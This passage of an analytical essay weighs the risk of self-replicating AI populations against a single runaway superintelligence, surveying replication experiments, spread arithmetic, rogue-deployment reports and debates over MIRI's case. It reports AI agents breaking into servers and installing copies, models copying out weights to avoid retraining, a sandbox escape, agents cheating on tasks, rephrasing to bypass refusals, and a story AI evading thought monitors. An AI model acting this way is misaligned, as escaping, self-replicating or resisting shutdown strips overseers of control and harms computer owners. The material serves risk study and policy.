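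The comparison with parasites is reassuring only while AIs depend on us. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies too. Feral AIs would need people to run power stations and replace broken chips, but machines might one day do that work. Boudry mentions an exception, the large Ice Age animals that our ancestors drove to extinction. He thinks it doesn't apply because feral AIs would face competition from domesticated ones. That argument requires the domesticated AIs to stay loyal and at least roughly as capable as the feral ones.

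**How close the danger is.** *Evolvable AI* asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry replied that the virus behind Covid-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while people have always controlled the evolution of AI. Müller and colleagues said he had misread the comparison. They meant that scientists knew the possible routes to such a pandemic in advance and that stricter rules could have narrowed them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. They say this ability could lead to an ecosystem even though it didn't evolve.

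A reader of Boudry's essay added that an escaped AI would start with whatever docility its makers had trained into it, just as feral dogs still wag their tails because their ancestors were pets. That docility could delay the danger. The length of the delay would depend on how quickly the AI's descendants multiplied and how much docility hindered their survival and replication.

Müller and colleagues argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, uncertainty is no reason to delay action. Boudry replies that caution can also cause deaths. Some countries suspended AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine over fears of blood clots, although Covid-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine did. But he endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, the measure that matters most to his opponents. The two sides mainly disagree about how close the danger is and how bad it would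 be.

### Must self-sufficient machines evolve beyond control?

In *Deconfusing AI and evolution*, Remmelt Ellen argues that nobody could control machinery that maintains and reproduces itself without human help, however well its makers designed it. Müller and colleagues don't go that far, because they believe people can still prevent uncontrolled evolution.

Such machinery would have to keep learning and replacing its parts in a world too complicated to model completely. Any built-in control could detect and correct only some of the effects those parts had on their surroundings, while selection would act on all of them. Over time, selection would favor parts whose effects helped the machinery last, and conditions that suit machines may not suit living things. Ellen doesn't think strict limits set in advance would solve the problem, because they would leave the system less able to adapt,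 perhaps too inflexible to ever become self-sufficient.

One reader replied that they could not see how the premises led to evolution, and asked how drifting values differ from fixed principles applied to new circumstances. For example, a doctor who stops prescribing a drug after poor trial results has changed her behaviour but not her aim.

Error correction is another difficulty for Ellen's argument. A machine can compare a copy with the original and discard it if a single digit differs, which no animal can do with its young. Ellen could correctly reply that unchanged code may have new effects in new surroundings, but the argument then resembles the proof that no program can detect every harmful program. Even if no control can catch every effect, the missed ones may not build up, or may not do so within any period people need to worry about. A sufficiently capable system might also keep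 correcting its parts faster than they drifted. Ellen would need to show that drift outpaces correction, and a proof that perfect control is impossible doesn't establish how fast either happens.

### When does a system become a lineage?

The distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to enforce unless regulators can tell when a system is crossing from one to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another response in PNAS, propose checking each AI system for five properties:

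- It can copy itself or start new instances on its own.
- Its instructions, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- Something introduces variation, such as further training or self-modification.
- Something favours some variants over others, such as test scores, sales or success at evading controls.
- It can reach the outside world, for example through a web browser, a cloud account or a robot.

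They want regulators to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable it is. They say the question is becoming urgent and cite Continual Harness, an agent that can revise its instructions, skills and memory during a single uninterrupted run. Such an agent has a source of variation and a way to keep the results, but if it can't make copies, selection has no population to act on. A much less capable program that could copy itself with small changes would be closer to becoming a lineage.

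Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of each system's ancestry, and to release a system only if it meets fixed conditions, such as being unable to acquire cloud computers by itself. These conditions are easier to audit than a general warning, but they are yes-or-no rules and don't measure how close a system is to spreading. Epidemiologists measure how readily a disease spreads by the average number of new infections each infection causes. For AI, the equivalent would be the average number of working copies each copy makes before someone removes it. The population grows if this number is above one and shrinks if it is below one, as with k in the nuclear pile. In the example of the sweeps, a variant that multiplies fivefold but loses 90% of its copies each time has a value of 0.5, and doubling its rate of copying would raise that to one.

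## Can today's AI systems copy themselves and spread?

In November 1988, a worm written by Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell University, got loose on the internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help, and each copy of this one made far more than one new copy. *The Morris Worm* says a friend of his told a reporter that it was a harmless experiment and had spread because of a programming error. According to Tom's Hardware, it infected about 10% of the internet within 24 hours.

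Morris's error was programming the worm to install another copy 14% of the time even when it found one already on the computer, as Control Engineering's *Throwback Attack* explains. A computer that the worm reached 50 times would have ended up with about eight copies, each slowing it down further. Morris asked a friend to post an anonymous apology with instructions for disabling the worm, but few people saw it in time.

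The worm had no intelligence and no goals, and its author wanted it to stop. Copying an AI system means moving far more data, but the system might work out for itself how to get into a machine its developers had never seen. Researchers have tested whether AI systems can replicate since at least 2023, often by telling them to copy themselves. Such tests measure ability and reveal little about what a system would do without instructions. A system that can make one copy may still be unable to keep a population of copies growing.

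### Early experiments

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, gave each AI system ten chances to set up a working copy of itself. The two best each succeeded seven times, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that of the 32 models Pan's team tested, 11 copied themselves when given prompts like "prevent yourself from being killed". The systems already had access to the place where the copy would go, so they didn't have to break in.

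RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that AISI published in 2025, breaks self-replication into parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights out, setting up copies, and keeping them running. Models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to set up copies and keep them running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but it got ten tries at each task. With ten tries, a system that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of passing.

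AISI also cautioned that passing every part wouldn't prove that a system could do the whole job. Each additional step adds another chance to fail. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark, describes an agent that found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it 53% of the time, and then copied itself 88% of the time using ready-made tools. It completed all three steps in about 37% of attempts.

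### Palisade's chain of copies

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, reported a test of the whole process. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 runs. In each, an AI agent had to break into a server that the researchers specified and install a working model and its harness there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions.

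The targets were deliberately weak. Each had one common type of security flaw and none of the defences that a company would normally add, such as software that watches for intruders. These are the results against the first target, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task:

| Model doing the work | Runs | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 9 | 19% |
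| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 12 | 33% |

The Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can hack and install software. To really escape, it would also have to get its own weights out of Anthropic.

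Most of the improvement from one Claude model to the next came in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 already gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it usually failed to transfer the weights or start the copy. These steps are similar to tasks that developers routinely train models to do, so models are likely to keep getting better at them even if nobody wants them to replicate.

Refusals were common but erratic. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 runs. The larger Qwen model refused 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% against the third. Describing the task differently could get it to comply. Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it not to refuse.

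In one test, Air and colleagues rented four servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first server and then left it alone. It broke into the second server and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to the third server, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. Each break-in used a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was ready to continue when the researchers stopped it.

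One completed chain doesn't show how often chains succeed. If each copy had one try and a one-in-three chance of success, a chain of three would succeed once in 27 attempts on average. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third. This decline doesn't prove that copies get worse at copying, because the targets differed.

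### How many attempts does growth take?

A copy that fails can try again, so the success rate of a single attempt doesn't determine whether a population grows. Growth still requires more than one working successor per copy on average. That average is

R = n × p

Here n is the number of attempts a copy makes before it is removed, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. For R to exceed one, n must be more than 1/p. That takes about 17 attempts at a success rate of 6%, just over three at 33%, and fewer than two at 81%. If we count refusals as failures, the larger Qwen model produced a third-generation copy in 6 of 421 runs, so it would need about 70 attempts.

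Each replication in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes. At an hour per attempt, a copy with a 33% success rate would need to survive for a little over three hours to produce one successor on average. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. In that time, such a copy could make 240 attempts and produce about 80 successors.

That isn't a realistic forecast, because it assumes that every machine the copy attacks is as easy to enter and as well equipped as Palisade's. Suppose only one machine in a hundred is suitable and the copy can't tell in advance which ones are. Its success rate falls to 0.33%, so 240 attempts produce an average of 0.8 successors and the population shrinks. If the copy could rule out most unsuitable machines within minutes, it could make many more attempts and the population might grow again. The share of suitable machines and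 the speed of finding them therefore matter as much as skill at breaking in.

Growth also leaves fewer machines to copy to. If R is 3 when every suitable machine is available, the population stops growing once two-thirds of those machines either have a copy or are secured. If R is 80, defenders would have to secure nearly 99% of them to prevent growth.

R is an average, so luck matters while there are few copies. If each copy makes a random number of successors, averaging 1.5, a population that starts with one copy has about a 42% chance of dying out. For a population that starts with ten independent copies, the chance is about one in 6,000. A single escape might therefore die out, but we shouldn't expect every escape in a long series to do so.

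Defenders can protect most of an ordinary worm's targets at once by fixing the flaw it uses, but an AI worm could look for another flaw. Researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow built one that devised a separate attack for each machine and ran its language model on computers it had already taken over. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, points out that human hackers traditionally decide how to attack each machine. This flexibility made the worm slower, and Gizmodo reports that it took about five days to infect half the test network.

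### What the laboratory left out

**Detection.** Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look very suspicious. The larger Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes. Sending them takes at least 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed.

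Air and colleagues reply that companies working on AI move files of this size all the time. In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from its own machine, though nobody had suggested this. A defender who watched only for large transfers between company computers would miss that download. But a company with no reason to run a language model on its servers could still easily notice one, because the model uses the chips heavily.

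**Scarce hardware.** Palisade's agents needed servers with specialised chips, which only a small fraction of servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers that an AI can reach and break into is probably the main obstacle to replication outside a laboratory. Their agents didn't have to search, because the prompt named the target. The search would be harder for the largest models, which need far more equipment than the single chip that runs Qwen3.6-27B.

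**Paying for computing.** An AI could rent servers instead of breaking into them. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) found no decisive barrier to this and estimated that AI agents with 5% of the market for one kind of email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Air and colleagues put the rent for the chip that runs Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, so $100 million would run about 6,000 to 11,000 copies for a year. The agents would have to take that market share from human criminals, who can use AI too, while police and banks tried to stop them.

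**Defenders who also use AI.** Import AI predicts that the internet will become an ecology of attacking and defending AI agents. A company's defenders can run a larger model than an intruder could bring along, give it full access to their systems, and have it look for flaws before anyone attacks. These advantages don't protect a device that its manufacturer no longer updates and its owner has forgotten.

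### Television boxes

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study by Anthropic, examines whether an AI could run on forgotten household electronics such as cheap television boxes. Zhou and Freeman bought 15 boxes at about $55 each, split a 26-billion-parameter model among them, and got it to run.

It ran at 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, so a 300-word answer takes about 17 minutes. Huxiu's *Anthropic实验显示AI模型具备受控自复制能力，小模型2026年底能力预测引关注* (2026) reports that the model would need 71 to 150 hours to set up a copy on another machine. This fits Zhou and Freeman's estimate that such a population would take days to double. If it doubled every four days and never ran short of devices, it would grow from one copy to 100,000 in about ten weeks.

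Criminals have already hijacked this many devices. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) describes Kimwolf, a network of more than two million, many of them television boxes. In groups of 15, two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies of the model. Together, the boxes would have only as much useful computing power as about 40 of the H100 chips used in data centres. The population would be very hard to switch off, but slow and not especially clever.

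The researchers tested spreading separately, on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a much larger Chinese open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. 量子位 explains that GLM-5.2 was installing a different model, with 8 billion parameters, rather than copying itself. Opus 4.6 didn't copy itself in Palisade's test either. Smaller models could do many of the steps but couldn't carry them out in sequence.

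Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' software launched the AI, the instructions told it to spread, and the targets required no password. Kurtzer concluded that even an experiment "engineered to succeed" had failed to demonstrate its headline claim. Zhou and Freeman concede much of this. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" and notes that they treat the results as an upper bound.

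Kurtzer's objections are strong against any claim that household devices are in danger today, but weaker against the forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. That forecast uses a general index of capability, however, and Huxiu points out that the index doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. Very small models have further to go. When Saxton ran a one-billion-parameter model on a home computer and gave it a list of three devices to control, it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist.

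When small models left notes for later copies, the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that such notes could supply the variation that evolution by selection needs, which perfect copies of the weights lack.

### Would an AI do this without being told?

Air and colleagues collect earlier evidence about whether models are inclined to copy themselves. In one 2025 experiment, more than half of the language models tested tried to do so under operational pressure when they had access to a computer cluster. In a 2024 experiment, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, but only after researchers had trained it further on documents indicating that its makers would retrain it to obey harmful requests. Without that further training, the rate was 0.5%. AISI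 saw no spontaneous attempts at self-copying in its evaluations, although success rates on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

These results suggest that current models rarely copy themselves unless something in the situation prompts them to. Instrumental convergence suggests that ordinary work could begin to prompt copying as developers train agents to finish longer tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* makes the related point that companies train models to be very aggressive about solving problems, or at least about convincing people that they have solved them. When METR gave agents its hardest tasks, they routinely tried to cheat.

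That research marks a change from METR's 2024 analysis, which considered agents that didn't yet exist. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model for a report covering February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found that AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they would run inside a company without its permission, but lacked the means to make these deployments robust if the company actively tried to shut them down.

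An agent inside an AI company already has the chips and possibly the weights, so it can skip most of the steps that Palisade tested. But it would be running on the computers of the people best able to find it. To keep running for long, it would probably have to leave the company's computers, and then it would need to find hardware and money.

A model with no inclination to spread can still do so if a person tells it to. Morris's worm had no inclination of its own, and every chain of copies in these experiments began with a human instruction. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts what would happen if this ability became widely available. Their median estimate of the chance that a worm attack would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample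 was small and the estimates very uncertain, but the experts interviewed by Live Science also considered human attackers the more immediate worry.

### Prompts that copy themselves

A self-copying prompt is a piece of text that gets an AI assistant to include the same text in what it writes, such as an email. If another person's assistant reads that email, it may do the same, so the prompt can spread without copying any model. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi in which such a prompt spread between applications that use language models.

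A prompt is much closer to Morris's worm than to an escaped AI in three respects. A prompt of 2,000 characters is about 60 million times smaller than the larger Qwen model's weights. It needs no chips of its own, because it uses models that other people are already paying to run. Changing a few of its words produces a new variant, whereas random changes to a model's weights would usually damage the model.

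A self-spreading prompt depends on the assistants that host it. If a company filters out the text or trains its model to ignore it, the prompt can stop spreading through all of that company's assistants at once. A model that runs from its own copied weights can't be stopped centrally in this way. The two methods could also be combined, since the agents in Palisade's chain passed on their instructions along with their weights.

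### Why companies no longer treat replication as a main threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI have published frameworks that tie safety measures to what their models can do. Air and colleagues trace how replication has become less important in both. Anthropic's first framework listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. In 2024, version 2.0 reduced it to a "checkpoint" that doesn't by itself require those safeguards, and in 2026 version 3.0 dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from the categories it tracks to those it only researches, so a model's ability to replicate no longer determines whether the company can release it.

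This is probably partly because replication seemed less useful as a warning sign than general autonomy. METR came to a similar view in 2024. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought the authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of rogue AIs, yet it gave low priority to a separate threshold for this threat. It preferred to test whether models could adapt and act on their own. An AI that can earn money, hide from the police and maintain its own computers would do well on such tests, so a company that ran them should notice it anyway. OpenAI's framework also reserves its tracked categories for dangers that meet several criteria, such as being measurable and severe.

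This makes sense for a company's own most advanced models, but the 2026 experiments weakened the case for it as a general approach. Qwen3.6-27B can break into an easy target and copy itself, but it is nowhere near able to automate AI research, so a threshold set at that ability would not cover it. Restoring the old thresholds wouldn't help here either, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks don't apply to models that other companies make and publish.

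### Outside the laboratory

The known incidents of 2026 involved some steps towards replication but not the whole process. Air and colleagues describe how Anthropic's Mythos Preview found and exploited real vulnerabilities and escaped from a sandbox, though it didn't transfer its weights. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that OpenAI said it had strengthened its monitoring and containment after an incident. There is no public report of an AI model copying its own weights onto other people's computers and continuing to spread.

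This absence is only moderately reassuring. A large, fast-growing population would be hard to miss, because victims would find unfamiliar models using their chips. A few copies on rented servers could go unnoticed for much longer, because an account with its bills paid on time would look like any other customer's to the rental company.

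## Does the danger of self-replicating systems replace the danger of a single mind?

The danger of self-replicating AI does not replace the danger of a single runaway mind, because each could happen without the other. A fairly ordinary model could spread across badly protected computers even if AI research became so hard that no intelligence explosion followed. A company could also build one system too capable to control, even if nobody ever let an AI copy itself. The table compares FOOM with the ecosystem scenario.

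| | One mind (FOOM) | Many self-replicating systems |
|---|---|---|
| What must be true | AI research speeds itself up sharply, one project keeps the gains, and its AI has the wrong goals and can resist correction | Each copy makes more than one lasting copy on average, and copies inherit differences that affect how well they spread |
| Warning | Perhaps only days to months, mostly inside one company | Probably months or years of incidents, though a small population could stay hidden |
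| Can people correct mistakes? | Yes, until the system can resist them | Yes, while copies are few, but partial clean-ups favour the copies that are hardest to remove |
| Where people could apply control | The few companies and large data centres that do leading AI research | Published weights, cloud accounts, insecure computers, and agents' permissions |
| Evidence against it | AI does all its own research and progress barely speeds up, or rivals stay level | Copies that get loose keep dying out, and those that survive clean-ups are no harder to remove |

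FOOM used to look harder to control than the table suggests. *Foom & Doom 1* describes the classic scenario as needing only a small team and very little computing power. Nobody could pick out that team's computer from millions of others. The leading AI systems now need enormous data centres, which governments can find.

Researchers could fairly easily collect evidence against the ecosystem scenario. They could release copies into a large sealed network, try to remove them, and measure whether the survivors became harder to find. The best test of FOOM is to automate AI research completely, which people who fear FOOM want to prevent.

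In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that critics of their work share no standard argument or text that they can respond to. The charge of unfalsifiability is most serious for the version of MIRI's case that no longer relies on FOOM. Well-behaved AIs don't count against that version, because its supporters expect weak systems to behave well. A fairer test would be whether researchers can study one generation of models and usually predict how the next will misbehave. If they could, it would be much harder to maintain that weak systems can't prepare us for strong ones.

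### Does MIRI's case need a sudden takeoff?

Yudkowsky and Soares meant the argument of their 2025 book to hold without an intelligence explosion. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier argues that their argument still needs a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that humanity gets only one try at controlling a superintelligence. Collier thinks this assumes that existing AIs are too different from a superintelligence to teach us anything about it. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, developers can learn from each system before they build the next. She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to pass almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but AI has spent plenty of time in between.

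Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025; IABIED is the book's initials). Harms imagines that astronomers spot an asteroid so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it, and failure would kill everyone. What engineers have learned from earlier spacecraft is useful, but it doesn't give them a second attempt. Harms argues that today's safety research is likewise relevant but not sufficient. If a weak AI tries to take over and fails, its makers learn something, but they still have no experience with an AI that could succeed.

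A commenter on Harms's essay argues that there will be no single crucial system. If people were genetically engineered to be a little cleverer and healthier with each advance in technology, the commenter says, they would gradually fill more of the top jobs in companies and governments, and no one would ever build "the superhuman". AI could take on responsibility in the same gradual way. Developers would release imperfect systems, watch them fail and fix the next version, as they did after Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage.

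Repeated correction works only while people can still correct the system, and gradual progress can carry them past that point. Suppose a company replaces its model every two months with a slightly better one, and the thirtieth is the first that could survive an attempt to shut it down. The company could retrain the twenty-ninth if it had a dangerous fault, but it couldn't retrain the thirtieth to remove the same fault, and nobody may have known in advance which model would be the first they couldn't correct.

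Every later model would be over that line too. If each of the next 20 carried a 1% chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 18%. Gradual progress could therefore mean many dangerous tries instead of one, although experience and help from trustworthy earlier models should make later tries safer.

People might also lose the ability to turn back even if no AI resists them. Another commenter on Harms's essay observes that little of the stock market's value depended on AI a few years ago, but people now cite the cost to the market as an argument against stopping AI. Similarly, if the engineered people in the example took over the government one post at a time, everyone else might find it very hard to get those posts back, even without a coup.

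### How much could people learn first?

Harms argues that researchers might learn less from early failures than they would hope. An AI with bad goals that is too weak to take over gains nothing by trying, so serious scheming might first appear in a system that can succeed. Researchers can partly address this by staging fake opportunities to escape and watching what a model does, but the method becomes less reliable as models get better at recognising tests.

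In a later exchange with Harms and his readers, Collier answered that whether an AI can take over the world depends on the world as well as on the AI. Biologists she had spoken to were extremely sceptical that an AI could design a biological weapon like the one in the book's story without many rounds of slow laboratory work. She thinks AI could surpass human experts across a wide range of abilities and still be unable to defeat humanity on its own. What people did during that period would matter a great deal, and they would have better AI to help them.

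Collier also conceded that her review had described the dispute in overly extreme terms. She still argues that the book's story requires some radical break between earlier systems and the fatal one, though not necessarily FOOM. She would accept that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but she rejects the book's claim that it certainly would.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar point about research. He asks how anyone can be so confident that future work, including work done with the help of AI, will be insufficient, even if today's methods are. He has put the risk at 1% to 10%, which he considers high.

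The danger can therefore be serious without a sudden takeoff. But the case for near-certain extinction seems to depend on something like one, because otherwise Yudkowsky and Soares have to rule out every way people might learn enough in time.

Progress that is smooth inside a company can also look sudden to everyone else. Ord warns that self-improvement would make each release a larger jump, so society would lose the chance to learn from AIs of intermediate power. If a company releases a model every three months and research becomes ten times faster, each release brings 30 months of progress at the old rate. The company's researchers could still study the versions in between, but regulators, rival companies and the public would never see them. Ord also points out that one misaligned AI doing this research could deliberately corrupt all its successors, so even the researchers would be learning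 from compromised systems.

### One mind that spreads as copies

The story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book combines the two dangers. The company Galvanic lets its new AI, Sable, think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable reasons mostly in long lists of numbers, which Galvanic has found makes it more capable than reasoning in words. Other AIs imperfectly translate some of those numbers into words. During the night, Sable's way of thinking changes so much that Galvanic's alarms no longer detect dangerous thoughts. Sable works out how to change its own weights and how to get out of the data centre.

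Yudkowsky and Soares compare the alarms to one trained to detect thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts. It might work in both English and Spanish but miss the same storm described in terms of electricity and air pressure. They also cite companies that had trained models, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users found that asking for forbidden content in Portuguese helped them get around the training.

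Collier thinks Sable's night amounts to a sudden leap. A commenter disagrees, arguing that Sable's advantage comes from three engineering advances no stranger than those that separate recent generations of real models. Earlier AIs in the story had also thought about avoiding retraining but were too weak to manage it. The Portuguese example makes it plausible that a safeguard could fail when a model starts thinking in an unfamiliar way, but it doesn't show that every safeguard would. Collier objects that the book assumes AI's abilities will defeat safeguards when it calls the abilities "deep" and the safeguards "shallow".

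According to Harms, Yudkowsky and Soares kept Sable, the AI in their story, from becoming vastly superintelligent until after it had beaten humanity, to show that the danger doesn't depend on FOOM. They also write that they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting until they could successfully turn on people.

Sable spreads as copies, and Collier asks why they would all stay loyal to one another throughout the takeover. Shared goals might hold them together at first, but Sable can change its own weights, so its copies could come to differ. A copy on rented servers might alter itself to earn more money, and one on stolen servers to avoid detection. If both kept their changes and passed them on, the single mind that escaped could become an ecosystem in which copies compete for the same chips and those that spread best become common.

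Each danger can also increase the other while the two are still separate. Faster AI research would let small models break into computers and copy themselves sooner. If a small model currently needs a year to catch up with a large one, doubling the pace of progress would cut that to six months. A spreading population of small models could also collect computing power that a more capable system later takes over.

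Theft also connects the two dangers. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a government that decides against letting the AI build a smarter one. Later, a foreign intelligence service steals a copy, and more reckless people run it. Even if a careful company stops its own research, it can't stop research that uses a copy of its model elsewhere.

### Could a single mind suppress its evolving rivals?

Someone who expects FOOM can reply that self-replicating AIs would be a temporary problem. A far more capable system could redesign itself deliberately, while the replicators would depend on useful variations arising. It could find the flaws in the world's computers first, repair them and lock the replicators out, much as Yudkowsky suggested in 2008. The replicators could then keep evolving only where that system allowed it.

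Being more intelligent than self-replicating systems doesn't guarantee the ability to suppress them. People are far more intelligent than rats and bacteria but haven't eliminated either. Computers are easier to defend than bodies, though, because an owner can repair the same flaw on millions of machines at once, so self-replicating programs would probably be easier to suppress than rats or bacteria.

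A better answer from critics is that replicators could do their damage years before any system could suppress them, because a system needs much less ability to copy itself onto a weakly defended server than to run AI research. People would have to deal with the replicators in the meantime. A single mind would also have to keep its own copies from diverging. It could check that their weights were identical, but copies still learning from different experiences would not stay identical for long.

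Even if one system did suppress all the others, people would benefit only if its goals were acceptable.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock, possibly a modest one, causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

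For example, self-replicating AIs might make fraud so common that banks restrict online payments. Hospitals might lose records to repeated break-ins, and people might stop trusting messages from officials. Although no single attack would have looked like the end of civilisation, together they would make a storm that damaged the power grid much harder to cope with, because repair crews couldn't buy parts easily and residents would ignore instructions.

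FOOM fits the decisive type and the ecosystem scenario fits the accumulative one, but neither match is exact. A worm that disabled power grids across the world in a day would be decisive even if it had evolved. A single very capable AI might prefer to weaken its opponents slowly, since that would attract less attention.

Accumulating damage is only existential if people can't recover from it, and societies have recovered from terrible wars and plagues. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, therefore treat failure to recover as a separate step that needs its own evidence. They apply the same standard to a gradual loss of control. If people let AI run more institutions but can still replace it or take decisions back, they have delegated power without permanently losing it. MIRI would need to show that people would lose this ability, and the commenter who expects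 AI to take over responsibilities gradually would need to show that they would keep it.

### Lee's doubts about both dangers

Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, is sceptical of both dangers, the single mind and the uncontrolled population. In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (2023), Lee accepts that AI could set off an intelligence explosion but doubts that intelligence would quickly bring control of the physical world. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible, but he couldn't build one himself. The bomb took tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars, and President Truman, not the physicists, decided how to use it.

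An AI that killed everyone would lose the workers who repair power lines and replace failed servers. Robots can't yet do all that work, so Lee expects any takeover to take decades, leaving plenty of time to change course. This is a strong objection to a takeover within days, but it is weaker against an AI that cooperates with people until it no longer needs them. Lee doubts that an AI could inspire loyal conspirators, but an AI might only need to hire people who didn't know who they were working for.

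*Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (2024) adds that training a leading model has become too complicated for one AI to take over suddenly. Meta credited about 170 people for Llama 2 and 736 for its Llama 3.1 models, even though it used earlier Llama models to prepare some of the newer models' training data. Lee also expects everyone to have a capable AI of their own, so a person could ask one chatbot for help against another. That protection would be much weaker if both chatbots were copies of the same model with the same faults.

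Lee argues that people who fear losing control to billions of AIs wrongly imagine them as ambitious, like humans. The software that drives Waymo's taxis forgets everything after each ride, and ChatGPT, when Lee wrote, started over with each conversation. Lee thinks people can leave tactical decisions to AI and keep the strategic ones, just as a taxi passenger chooses the destination. Many agents now keep notes from one task to the next, so the point about memory is weaker now. The evolutionary argument doesn't depend on ambition, since the parasites in the Tierra simulation had none.

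In the 2023 essay, Lee found it reassuring that an expert's list of the most important cyberattacks on physical facilities included only three from the previous 15 years. In one of them, hackers cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015. Lee wrote that such attacks would still be only a nuisance if AI made them 100 times more common and ten times more damaging. That would be about 20 attacks a year. If all of them resembled the Ukrainian one, each might cut off power to two million people. Most countries could survive this, but it is more than a nuisance, and such damage could be part of the slow weakening that Kasirzadeh describes.

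### Different dangers, different remedies

People who fear an intelligence explosion want to slow AI research or keep it under human control. Ord lists several possible restrictions:

- close monitoring of automated research, with people keeping meaningful control
- a limit on how much capability can rise in a month
- compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels of capability
- bans on some methods of self-improvement

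He wants companies to report generation times, including those of the two main stages of training. A sudden fall in these times could warn regulators that progress was about to speed up.

Yudkowsky and Soares go much further. They want it to be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Leading training runs use tens of thousands. Collier says this would wreck the world economy. Harms replies that eight such chips cost over $200,000, so the rule would affect few people directly, and everyone could keep using existing AI. One commenter on his essay estimates that over a tenth of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, depends on AI, and expects a ban on further development to cause a market crash and perhaps a small recession. If the danger is anywhere near what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, that harm would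 be small by comparison. If the danger is closer to MacAskill's estimate, less costly measures look more attractive, provided they work.

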